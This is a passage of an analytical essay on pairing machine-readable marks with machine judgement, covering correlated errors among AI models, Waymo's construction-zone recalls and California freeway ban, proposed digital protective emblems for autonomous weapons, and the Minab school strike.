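| Both must agree to stop it | 28 | 1 | 533 |

The either-can-stop rule saves 8 more valuables than the tag alone but also keeps 89 more pieces of junk, so it is better only if L is more than about 11 times B. Below that ratio, the mark can replace judgement as long as c and f don't change, because adding the robot's judgement causes more trouble than it prevents.

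Requiring agreement makes sense when false marks are common and scrapping a valuable does only modest harm. If f rises to 0.2, the tag alone keeps 180 pieces of junk, while the agreement rule keeps 18 but scraps 18 more valuables. The agreement rule is then better if L is less than 9 times B. It reduces the harm from forgeries, but a genuine tag no longer protects an object that looks like junk.

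### When both make the same mistake

The table assumes that the robot judges untagged valuables as accurately as tagged ones, but it may well judge them less accurately. The researcher on leave hasn't tagged her samples because she is away, and her absence is also why they are dusty and look abandoned.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the usual correction of adding a covariance to the probability that both tests miss. If the correlation between the robot's two kinds of miss is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.06, and the probability that both miss rises from 0.02 to 0.08. Of the 10 valuables without a readable tag, judgement now saves 2 instead of 8. If the false alarms stay independent, the either-can-stop rule still keeps 98 pieces of junk, so its total cost rises from 136 to 250,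 which is worse than the tag alone. The agreement rule's total cost falls slightly, to 419, because tag and judgement now recognise the same valuables more often, but it is still the worst of the three.

Medicine has the same problem with repeated tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) discusses a test for blood in stool that found 9 of 10 bowel cancers. If a repeat test made independent errors, counting either positive result would raise the proportion found to 99%. If the two tests' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 94.5%. In the records, the repeat test missed the same cancer, so the proportion stayed at 90%, and another 48 of the 1,299 people without cancer got a positive result. With only ten cancers, the true gain could be larger, but the extra false alarms are well established.

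Asking several AI models instead of one may not improve the robot's judgement, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

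Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. Errors were almost perfectly correlated when the same model was asked again, and the correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6. They also showed that in an idealised committee, where each member is right with probability a and the correlation is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ) however many members there are, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, that limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single model.

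Li and Hai reduced loss more by accounting for the severity of each kind of error than by accounting for correlations between errors. On their scale, a simple majority vote had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of votes required according to the severity of each kind of error, as if the errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it only to 50.77.

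Adding a mark to one model's judgement may help more than adding several more models, because many of the mark's errors have different causes from the model's. For example, a tag can fall off a microscope whether or not the microscope looks valuable. This advantage disappears if the mark and the judgement depend on the same record.

On 28 February 2026 an air strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress were pressing for the military's findings. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, investigators found that American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts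 noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, expected the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent entries. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. The analysts' 2019 note could have given the planners a second opinion if it had been in a system they used.

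## Roads made readable for self-driving cars

The intelligence record on the Minab school was years out of date, but a road record can go out of date in minutes, as soon as a crew puts cones across a lane that a car's map shows as open. Driverless cars therefore have to combine information people have prepared for them with what their own sensors detect.

### What a car can read and what it must work out

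Road authorities supply lane paint, signs and cones, which human drivers use too. Some also publish data on closures or broadcast radio messages from traffic signals. Companies such as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, add detailed maps of their own. A survey car first records the lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in three dimensions. When a driverless car drives down the same street, its software matches what the sensors detect to the map. This gives the car its exact position and the location of things it can't detect yet, such as a stop line hidden behind a lorry.

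Each kind of preparation leaves some work for machine judgement:

| Preparation | What the car can read from it | What the car still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Lane paint | Where each lane runs | Whether an old line still applies in a work zone |
| Signs and cones | Speed limits, closures, permitted turns | Which lane a sign refers to, and where a row of cones leads |
| Detailed map | The fixed layout, including parts out of view | What has changed since the survey |
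| Closure data | Which lanes a crew plans to close, and when | Whether the crew has closed them yet |
| Radio messages | The state of the next signal, or a hazard round a bend | What people and vehicles without transmitters will do |

However well a road is prepared, a car still has to detect sudden hazards itself, such as a mattress that has just fallen off a van or a child about to run into the road.

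### Paint that a camera can pick out

Road authorities have standardised markings for human eyes for more than a century. In *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving*, Deegan and Jenkin (2026) warn that a camera may fail to read these markings in poor light, in bad weather or when the paint is highly reflective. They draw on imaging science, vehicle dynamics and tests of road-paint samples to identify four properties that matter, which are spatial layout, colour, contrast and retroreflectivity.

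The spatial layout of lane markings includes the width of a line and the length of its dashes. Width matters because a distant line covers very few pixels. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that covers an angle of 60 degrees, a 10 cm line 50 metres away is about 3 pixels wide, and a 15 cm line is about 5. The wider line is more likely to remain detectable despite some dirt or blur. The American sign manual of 2023 suggests lines at least 6 inches (about 15 cm) wide on freeways.

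The colour of a road line can indicate its meaning. In Germany, for example, yellow lines in roadworks override the permanent white ones. If a car's camera system can't distinguish the two colours, perhaps under orange street lamps, the car could follow the wrong line.

Contrast is the difference in brightness between a line and the road, divided by the brightness of the road. A line that reflects 60% of the light has a contrast of 5 against asphalt that reflects 10%. The same line has a contrast of only 0.7 against pale concrete that reflects 35%. Repainting the line in a brighter white would raise the contrast a little, but adding a black border would raise it more.

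Retroreflectivity is a surface's ability to send light back towards its source. Road crews mix tiny glass beads into paint so that lines shine in a driver's headlights. High retroreflectivity generally helps human drivers at night, but Deegan and Jenkin include it among the conditions in which a camera may fail, presumably because a very bright line can overload the sensor. A road authority that chose the most reflective paint could therefore make its lines harder for some cars to read.

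Deegan and Jenkin want to keep the existing requirements for people and add requirements for cameras. Their advice has a sound physical basis, but testing a paint sample can't show how often a moving car will lose a worn line in the rain. Before spending a lot of money on repainting, an authority should repaint one road and count how often the same cars lose its lines before and after the work.

Better paint also doesn't help with lines that no longer apply. When a road crew shifts the lanes but leaves the old lines in place, those lines are more misleading if they are crisp than if they are faded.

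### Data about closed lanes

Closure data can warn a car about a work zone long before its cameras can detect the cones. In the United States, road authorities can publish this data in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange. A record describes where the work is, when it takes place and how it affects the lanes. By the end of 2024, 27 feeds in this format covered more than half of the country.

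511 SF Bay, the San Francisco Bay Area's public traveller information programme, publishes a feed of planned and active closures on freeways, state highways and local streets, though only for jurisdictions that take part. Anyone with an email address can ask for access. The default limit is 60 requests an hour, which would let a company fetch the feed once a minute and pass it on to all its cars.

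Information about a lane closure has to go through several systems before a car can use it, as California's transport department describes (Caltrans, 2025). Somebody enters the location, perhaps in the department's Lane Closure System. A worker on site or a central office then has to update the record as work starts and stops. Another system publishes the record, and a roadside radio, a satellite radio service or a routing app delivers it to the traveller. If a crew due to start at 10 p.m. puts out its cones at 9:40 and nobody updates the record, every car that relies on the feed will treat the lane as open for twenty minutes after it has closed.

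The original entry can also be wrong. Two officials review each closure in the Californian system, but the software can't check whether the person who entered the closure gave the right number of lanes. Ramps are harder to enter correctly than main lanes, because the system's location references generally leave them out. The records also lacked the detailed shape of the closed lanes, so a research team working for Caltrans had to rely on an AI model's judgement to extract the shape from dashcam video, and then added it to the records.

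Another remedy is to put the transmitter in the traffic barrel. Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* (2026) describes tests of "smart barrels" that report their own position. On a test track they were accurate to within 50 cm, which is enough to identify the lane a barrel is in, since a freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide. The barrels also tie the record much more closely to the actual closure, because the record changes when a worker moves a barrel. The project, which has Toyota as a partner, is meant to compare how human drivers and automated cars behave around work zones before and after they get the data. It runs until April 2027, so as of late 2026 the effect on safety is still unknown.

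Even a good feed can't replace a car's own ability to detect a closure. Suppose one in 100 stretches of freeway has a closed lane at night, and the feed lists 90% of these closures and no false ones. An unlisted stretch then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a closed lane. But a car that drives over 20 unlisted stretches has about a 2% chance of meeting a closure, and a fleet that makes 1,000 such trips a night will meet closures about 20 times.

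### Messages from signals and other vehicles

Radio messages can reach a car faster than a published feed. A traffic signal can broadcast its current colour and a small map of the junction, and a roadside unit can warn of a sharp curve, a lower speed limit or a lane closure ahead. Cars can also broadcast their own position and speed. Unlike cameras, these messages work through fog and round corners.

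Some information that would help a self-driving car doesn't exist yet when the car needs it. Many American traffic signals stay green longer when an upstream sensor detects another vehicle. The controller can't transmit the time the green will end, because that depends on traffic that hasn't arrived. Engineers could make the signal predictable by fixing its timing, but then it would no longer respond to traffic.

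A receiver is useful only where other people have installed transmitters. If a car receives messages from four vehicles at a junction, there may still be others without transmitters, and most cyclists and pedestrians carry none.

### The operating domain

Limiting where a car may drive can also reduce the judgement it needs. A driving system's *operating domain* (engineers call it the operational design domain) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as particular roads, speeds and kinds of weather. It corresponds to what Robbins calls a machine's boundaries. A permit can turn the domain into a legal envelope by allowing the company to run cars without drivers only inside it. A regulator can then shrink the envelope without understanding or redesigning the software.

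Banning a self-driving car from certain places works well only if the car can tell where those places are. A ban on freeways is easy to follow, because a map can list every freeway and ordinary streets don't suddenly become freeways. A ban on entering construction zones is much harder to follow, because the car has to recognise a construction zone to stay out of it, and it may be unable to.

Floods are a similar problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems whose software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo tightened its operating limits and updated its maps. A company can keep its cars off flood-prone roads in heavy rain without teaching them to judge how deep the water is, though this reduces service for passengers.

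### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says that one of its cars on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

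Waymo said that in the May incidents its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better perception, or cones that are easier to detect, would address the first problem. If the car detects the cones and drives between them anyway, the software needs to weigh the risks differently, because people may be working in a coned-off lane.

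Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems and updated them all between 16 and 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Its filing says its cars returned to freeways on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that freeway rides for the public resumed from 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

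The June update did not solve the problem, which came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with at least 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, in which case the rate per mile fell.

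Two events prompted the state to act. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police weave across the lanes with their lights flashing to slow traffic. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

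The two events seem more likely to have happened on 9 and 10 November than on 5 and 6 November, the dates given in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall documents list three incidents on 9 November, which matches the number of cars on Route 101, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, places both events in the previous week.

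On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Potter, Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

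The cars could still drive on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV set no date for a decision.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy as of 30 November, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

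The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car has to remember a hand signal because, unlike a painted line, the signal may be gone when the view clears. Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

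### Whether the cars had closure data

Machine-readable closure data for Bay Area freeways existed. Besides the 511 SF Bay feed, there is a Caltrans web portal with lane-closure reports and information on planned and unplanned events. The California DMV's *Caltrans Commercial Wholesale Web Portal2* (2026), a memo to the industry, encourages makers of driverless cars to use the portal but doesn't require it.

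It isn't public whether the Route 101 closure appeared in either source or whether Waymo's cars used them. In its July recall report, Waymo mentioned operational changes that "better identify" planned construction zones. That suggests Waymo had some source of closure data by the summer, but it didn't name one.

The missing facts determine who should fix what. If the feed listed the closure and Waymo wasn't using the feed, Waymo can start using it. If the listing was missing, late or for the wrong lane, contractors and road officials need to keep better records. If the cars had a correct listing and drove in anyway, more data won't help. The DMV could ask for this information after every such incident and publish it.

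As far as is known, nobody forged anything in these cases. The Phoenix signs were genuine and in place, but the cars missed them, which lowered coverage as much as if the signs had been absent. A missing or hours-old record could have the same result, even if nobody falsified it. A car needs a rule that allows for both failures, and the either-can-stop rule does. The car should stay out of a lane if the feed lists a closure or the sensors detect cones, even when the other source shows the lane as clear. The drawback is an occasional detour around a work zone that the crew has already left.

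Traffic breaks are harder to communicate through data. Officers can start one within moments, so a published feed would probably list it too late. A patrol car could broadcast a radio message, but only if the police had fitted a transmitter and Waymo a receiver. Otherwise the Waymo car, like a human driver, has to recognize the traffic break from the sight of a police car weaving across the road with flashing lights.

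### The crash figures

Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. According to Potter, the 82% figure covers rider-only miles, which are driven with nobody at the wheel. These are the company's own figures, but they would have to be very wrong for the cars to be more dangerous than human drivers on average.

However, an average over all those miles is a poor measure of the risk at closed freeway lanes. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a closure, and injury is 100 times as likely on that mile as on others. The total risk would rise by only about 1%, so an 82% reduction would become 81.8%. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they add nothing to an injury count, even if a worker had to step out of the way to avoid being hit.

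The figures and the restriction are therefore compatible. Replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars may well prevent many injuries, but the cars may still expose road crews to a risk that an ordinary driver rarely would. The restriction also has a downside, since some passengers will now take freeway trips with human drivers instead. The state could reasonably accept that for a while, because the ban doesn't affect Waymo's much larger business on city streets, where it was still giving more than half a million rides a week.

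### Better roads or better cars

In *Safe Automated Driving Needs Smarter Roads*, Deublein (2026) argues that roads should be prepared for self-driving cars, and that safety depends on vehicles, infrastructure and institutions together. He works at the Swiss Council for Accident Prevention and wrote in a personal capacity on the website of FERSI, an association of European road-safety research institutes. He says markings should be legible to both people and machines, so a worn line or a sign hidden by a branch is no longer a minor defect. He also wants roadside radio and current maps to cover what a car can't detect, with enough redundancy that one failure doesn't leave a dangerous gap.

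The argument for making roads readable to machines is strongest where a car needs information it couldn't work out for itself, such as a closure three miles ahead. Well-prepared roads also help everyone else. Caltrans cites an estimate of 106,000 work-zone crashes in the United States in 2021, with 956 deaths, when very few cars drove themselves. Clearer closures might have prevented some of those crashes.

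Opponents argue that a car must handle roads as they are. Towns differ greatly in how much they spend on upkeep, and snow hides even well-painted lines. If cars are safe only on well-kept roads, poorer places will get them last or get more dangerous ones. A company could also use demands for better roads to pass its costs on to taxpayers, or blame a faded line for a crash that a competent driver would have avoided. Attackers might also imitate any new sign or transmitter.

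California's conditions for Waymo follow this second view, as they require evidence about the cars and nothing from Caltrans. That seems right as a minimum. Better signs might have helped the Phoenix cars, which drove past the ones already there, but a car that enters a freeway at speed has to be able to read existing signs. The flashing red lights on school buses are about as clear and standardised as a road signal can be, yet Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating numerous cases of Waymos passing stopped buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

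China has invested more heavily in roadside equipment. Its government backs a programme called vehicle-road-cloud integration and chose 20 pilot cities for it in 2024. Cameras, radar and radio units at junctions detect vehicles and pedestrians and send their positions to equipped cars, including cars whose view is blocked. Waymo puts most of the equipment on the vehicle, so its cars can use junctions without roadside equipment. The difference is one of degree, because Chinese robotaxis also carry their own sensors and Waymo maps its cities in advance.

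Whether it costs less to equip roads or cars depends on how many cars share the road equipment. Suppose a city has 2,000 junctions and equipping each one costs £50,000, or £100 million in total. If 10,000 cars use the equipment, it costs £10,000 per car, and better sensors on the cars might be a better use of the money. If a million cars use it, it costs £100 per car. But the city has to pay before most of those cars exist, and then maintain every unit.

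The two approaches also fail in different places. When a roadside unit breaks, every car that depends on it loses information at that junction, but cars elsewhere are unaffected. A fault in Waymo's software can appear in any of its cities, as the construction-zone problem did in Phoenix and then in the Bay Area. Roadside equipment is therefore a useful check on a car's own software, provided that the car can still stop safely without it.

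## Protective emblems and weapons that select their own targets

For more than 150 years, armies have used marks meant for human enemies to read to protect their medical services. Now that some weapons select their own targets, machines have to be able to read those marks too. A self-driving car can usually slow down and stop if it can't interpret a road, but a guided shell can't stop. The soldiers it is falling towards also have much more to gain by confusing it than most people have by confusing a car.

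### What the emblems do in law

The First Geneva Convention of 1864 made a red cross on a white background the sign of military medical services. The red crescent and the red crystal, a diamond-shaped frame that states added in 2005, have the same legal effect. Medical staff wear an emblem on armbands and display it on ambulances, field hospitals and hospital ships. Governments and their armed forces issue the emblem and can also authorise civilian hospitals to use it.

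Under the treaty that introduced the red crystal, the duty to spare medical staff and buildings comes from their legal status, which the emblem signals but doesn't create. A commander who knows that a building is a hospital can't attack it just because it displays no emblem.

A hospital can lose its protection if somebody uses it to harm the enemy, for example by directing artillery from its roof. Treating wounded fighters doesn't count as harming the enemy, nor does a medic carrying a pistol to defend patients. Even when a hospital is misused, the attacker must normally give a warning and allow reasonable time for the misuse to stop. The attacker must still take account of the harm to patients.

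Additional Protocol I of 1977, a major treaty on the conduct of war, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. Soldiers who drive up to a checkpoint in a marked ambulance and open fire commit perfidy. Using the ambulance only to move ammunition is also illegal, because it misuses the emblem, but it isn't perfidy unless the deception serves to kill, injure or capture someone.

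An emblem is therefore only evidence of legal status, and sometimes it is misleading:

| What is there | Emblem | May the enemy attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| A working hospital whose flag has blown away | None | No |
| An ambulance collecting the wounded | Genuine | No |
| An ammunition store with a red cross painted on it | Forged | Yes, within the usual limits on civilian harm |
| A hospital with a machine gun firing from its roof | Genuine | Normally only after an unheeded warning, and within the same limits |

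A weapon that attacked everything without a protective emblem would destroy a hospital that had lost its flag. If it also spared everything with an emblem, it would spare an ammunition store or a machine gun that displayed one. Sparing them could seriously disadvantage the attacker, but it wouldn't be illegal.

### An emblem for radar and radio

Many weapons have no sensor that can detect a painted cross. The SMArt 155 artillery shell scans the ground within about 150 metres using infrared and millimetre-wave sensors. It attacks an object that matches at least two of three criteria (shape, material and temperature) without needing a person to confirm the target. Armies often use the same model of armoured vehicle for fighting and for carrying the wounded, and painting a cross on one barely changes its shape, material or temperature.

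Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, propose an emblem that weapons could detect by radar, infrared and radio as well as by sight. Most of them work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, and the German defence ministry funded the work. Their most detailed design is for a fixed hospital. It uses radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in many door passes, in which a tag replies when a reader sends it a radio signal. The exchange has five steps:

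1. The hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal that contains its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal, works out its own position by satellite and queries a database of protected sites.
3. The database confirms that a protected site is at that position and that the code is authentic.
4. The weapon sends a radio signal to the hospital's RFID tag.
5. The tag replies, and the weapon abandons the attack and steers away.

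The database ties the emblem to a place. Someone who recorded the hospital's broadcast and replayed it from an ammunition store several kilometres away would gain little, because the database lists no hospital there.

Hinck and colleagues estimate that the signals could give up to 30 seconds' notice before a missile arrives. At 250 metres per second, a missile travels 7.5 km in that time. But the range of RFID varies from a few metres to several kilometres, depending on the equipment and surroundings. If the missile could read the hospital's tag only from within 500 metres, it would have two seconds left to turn away.

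They also suggest a simpler mark for missiles that navigate by comparing the shape of the ground with a stored map. A field hospital could arrange its tents or containers in a cross of standard dimensions, which the missile could detect with its radar altimeter. The hospital would need no transmitter, but the missile would have to carry a list of shapes to avoid.

Hospitals can already give their coordinates to the warring parties, but this doesn't always protect them. Hinck and colleagues cite the American air strikes of October 2015 that destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. A check by the weapon itself could identify a hospital that headquarters had overlooked, as long as the weapon didn't rely on the same faulty list.

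### Moving medics and unreachable databases

The five-step exchange doesn't work for an ambulance, because it has no fixed position for the database to list. A medic on foot can't carry a radar transmitter. A large vehicle could, but the signal would reveal its position and that of any troops nearby, so Hinck and colleagues recommend short-range tags or visual emblems for mobile units.

Other ideas for protecting people on the move include tagging weapons instead of medics and training AI to recognise wounded or surrendering people. With image recognition, the medics closest to the fighting would depend mainly on machine judgement. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the American military's AI targeting system, Maven, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven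 was correct less than 30% of the time. Current systems are probably much better, but no camera can see the emblem on an armband that is covered in mud.

The exchange also fails when the weapon can't reach the database, which is likely in a war where both sides jam radio signals. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could step in when a case is unclear, but the same jamming may cut off that person too. The designers then have to choose what the weapon does by default. If it aborts whenever it detects an emblem it can't check, an army can protect an ammunition store with a fake transmitter and a jammer. If it continues, a real hospital loses its emblem's protection whenever anyone jams the link.

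A digital certificate would help, because a weapon could check it without a network connection. A trusted organisation signs a small file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Web browsers use such certificates to check that websites are genuine. Hinck and colleagues suggest the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as the central authority. They consider a blockchain, a shared database with no central owner, too complex and error-prone. Issuing certificates would be a new role for the ICRC, since governments authorise the use of painted emblems.

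The certificate has to fit into whatever carries it. In the usual format it takes up 1–2 kilobytes. By their figures, a QR code can hold 2 kilobytes and a passive RFID tag, which has no battery, can hold 1 kilobyte, so the certificate would fit in a QR code but might have to be shortened for a passive tag. A QR code on a roof also has to be readable from the air. The largest standard version is 177 squares wide, so if a weapon's camera needed each square to be 10 cm across, the code would be nearly 18 metres wide.

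Anyone could photograph that code and paint a copy on another roof. The certificate could include the hospital's position to prevent this, but that again rules out ambulances. A weapon without a connection also cannot receive notice that the issuer cancelled a certificate after launch.

### Why an automatic emblem is tempting to abuse

Hinck and colleagues point out that armies would be more tempted to fake their proposed emblem than a painted cross, which is a serious problem for the proposal. A painted cross can persuade an enemy not to shoot, but the emblem could halt an attack with no human involvement, so a successful fake would be more useful.

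Misuse of a radio emblem would also be harder to detect. A journalist can photograph a red cross on an ammunition truck, but not a false radio signal. A drone with a poor connection might turn away from a target without its operators knowing, and even if they knew, they might struggle to establish whether the emblem was justified.

The temptation to cheat would remain even if weapons were programmed to balance the risks correctly. If destroying a hospital is 19 times as bad as wrongly sparing an ammunition store, then by Elkan's rule a weapon should spare buildings that display the emblem until more than 19 out of 20 emblems are false, so a great deal of cheating would still work. A commander whose troops are under fire from the store's shells might well put the ratio much lower, and would then stop trusting the emblem at a lower share of false emblems.

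One of their replies is that the issuer could revoke a misused emblem, or even all of the offending side's emblems. This deters cheating only if someone discovers it. Weapons would have to record each attack they abandoned, and someone would then have to find out what was really at the site, possibly behind enemy lines.

Revoking a single emblem after an inspection seems reasonable. Revoking all of one side's emblems in response to fraud by its army would be dangerous. Its real hospitals would still be protected by law, but weapons would no longer recognise them, which would put patients at risk.

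Another reply is to let a person review suspicious cases and override a false emblem. Hinck and colleagues concede that this would still halt the attack until the person decided, giving the other side time to defend itself or destroy the weapon. Review is more practical for a drone that can circle for ten minutes than for a missile that will arrive in thirty seconds. The reviewer also needs information that the weapon doesn't have, such as a recent photograph of the site.

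The attacker can cheat too, by leaving the emblem check out of the software, adding an override or jamming the hospital's transmitter. Every country would have to fit the equipment to its new weapons, and modify or retire its old ones. Hinck and colleagues doubt that all manufacturers and governments would do so. Their emblem could still be an extra safeguard against some weapons striking a fixed hospital, but it would be reckless to treat the absence of an emblem as permission to attack.

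### Testing software on the existing emblems

Armies can check whether their software recognises existing emblems without waiting for a new one. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, calls for pass/fail tests of American targeting algorithms. An algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Commanders would also have to certify, before deploying a system, that it had been validated for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their area.

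The US Defense Department requires a legal review of autonomous weapons. But according to a Just Security article, it does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors, and it has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article argues that this gap breaches the duty under Additional Protocol I and customary law to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the argument has to rest on customary law.

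According to the article, protective emblems appear to be missing from military training data or treated as background noise. That is plausible because much of the data comes from combat, but outsiders can't check because the datasets are classified. The lack of a requirement to recognize emblems also doesn't prove that the software fails to recognize them. A test would settle the question and cost far less than building recognition of a new emblem into every weapon.

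A program that never recommended a strike would pass a test containing only protected sites, so the test must also include military targets. It must also be large. If an algorithm makes no mistakes on 300 marked hospitals and vehicles, the testers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100. To bring that down to 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 examples without a mistake. These figures apply only if the test pictures resemble the images the system will process in war, including those with smoke, darkness and half-hidden emblems.

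Recognising the three emblems wouldn't protect everyone who delivers aid. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of World Central Kitchen, a food charity. Many such organisations use their own logos, which don't have the legal standing of the red cross. Software can also mistake their work for military activity, because aid workers often travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds and use a lot of radio equipment. Just Security therefore calls for the ICRC to help set international standards for training data that cover humanitarian workers as well as emblems.

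The article accepts that an enemy might misuse emblems but argues that the duty to protect civilians would remain. This is legally sound. In practice, an army would want the software to refer a suspicious emblem to a person, who could look for evidence that a hospital had lost its protection and arrange a warning.

### The outdated record on the Minab school

Emblem tests wouldn't have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because schools aren't entitled to use the red cross and the mistake was in the targeting data. At least two missiles hit the site, which was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian deaths, has identified 157 people killed, 123 of them aged 13 or younger.

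The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. By September, according to press accounts that 凤凰网 summarised, the government had still not publicly accepted responsibility or released the review. What is known of its findings comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the old military label, which worked as a mark in a database, came from the same outdated intelligence as the target's coordinates. People and software that trusted the label would have made the same mistake no matter how well they read it.

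The evidence doesn't show that AI mistook the school for a base. Investigators listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence and old images. As far as the press accounts show, they meant that staff expected Maven to catch such problems. Völkerrechtsblog describes an earlier internal account that blamed human error, not the technology. The same article cites reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyse intelligence, but doesn't establish that Claude processed the record on the school.

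AI may still have made the old error more dangerous. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to check it. American and Israeli forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war, about one every three minutes. That pace makes the argument plausible, but the false label was years old, and a slower operation could also have relied on it.

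The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. They said that officials ignored these alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the software had marked the intelligence as old, and people chose to go ahead anyway. This seems to conflict with the account of staff waiting for Maven to flag old data, unless the alerts were in a different system or reached different people.

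The case also weakens the argument that human review can generally resolve doubtful marks. People were involved in the Minab decision, but a reviewer needs time, current information and the authority to delay a strike. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. It is uncertain whether the programme would have saved this school, but it was meant to supply the kind of information that the old record lacked.

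More machine judgement could help here. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Software could have flagged a conflict between the satellite images and the military label without being certain that the building was a school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks can work only if a conflict between the image and the record stops the strike until someone resolves it.

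### What the ICRC would leave to people

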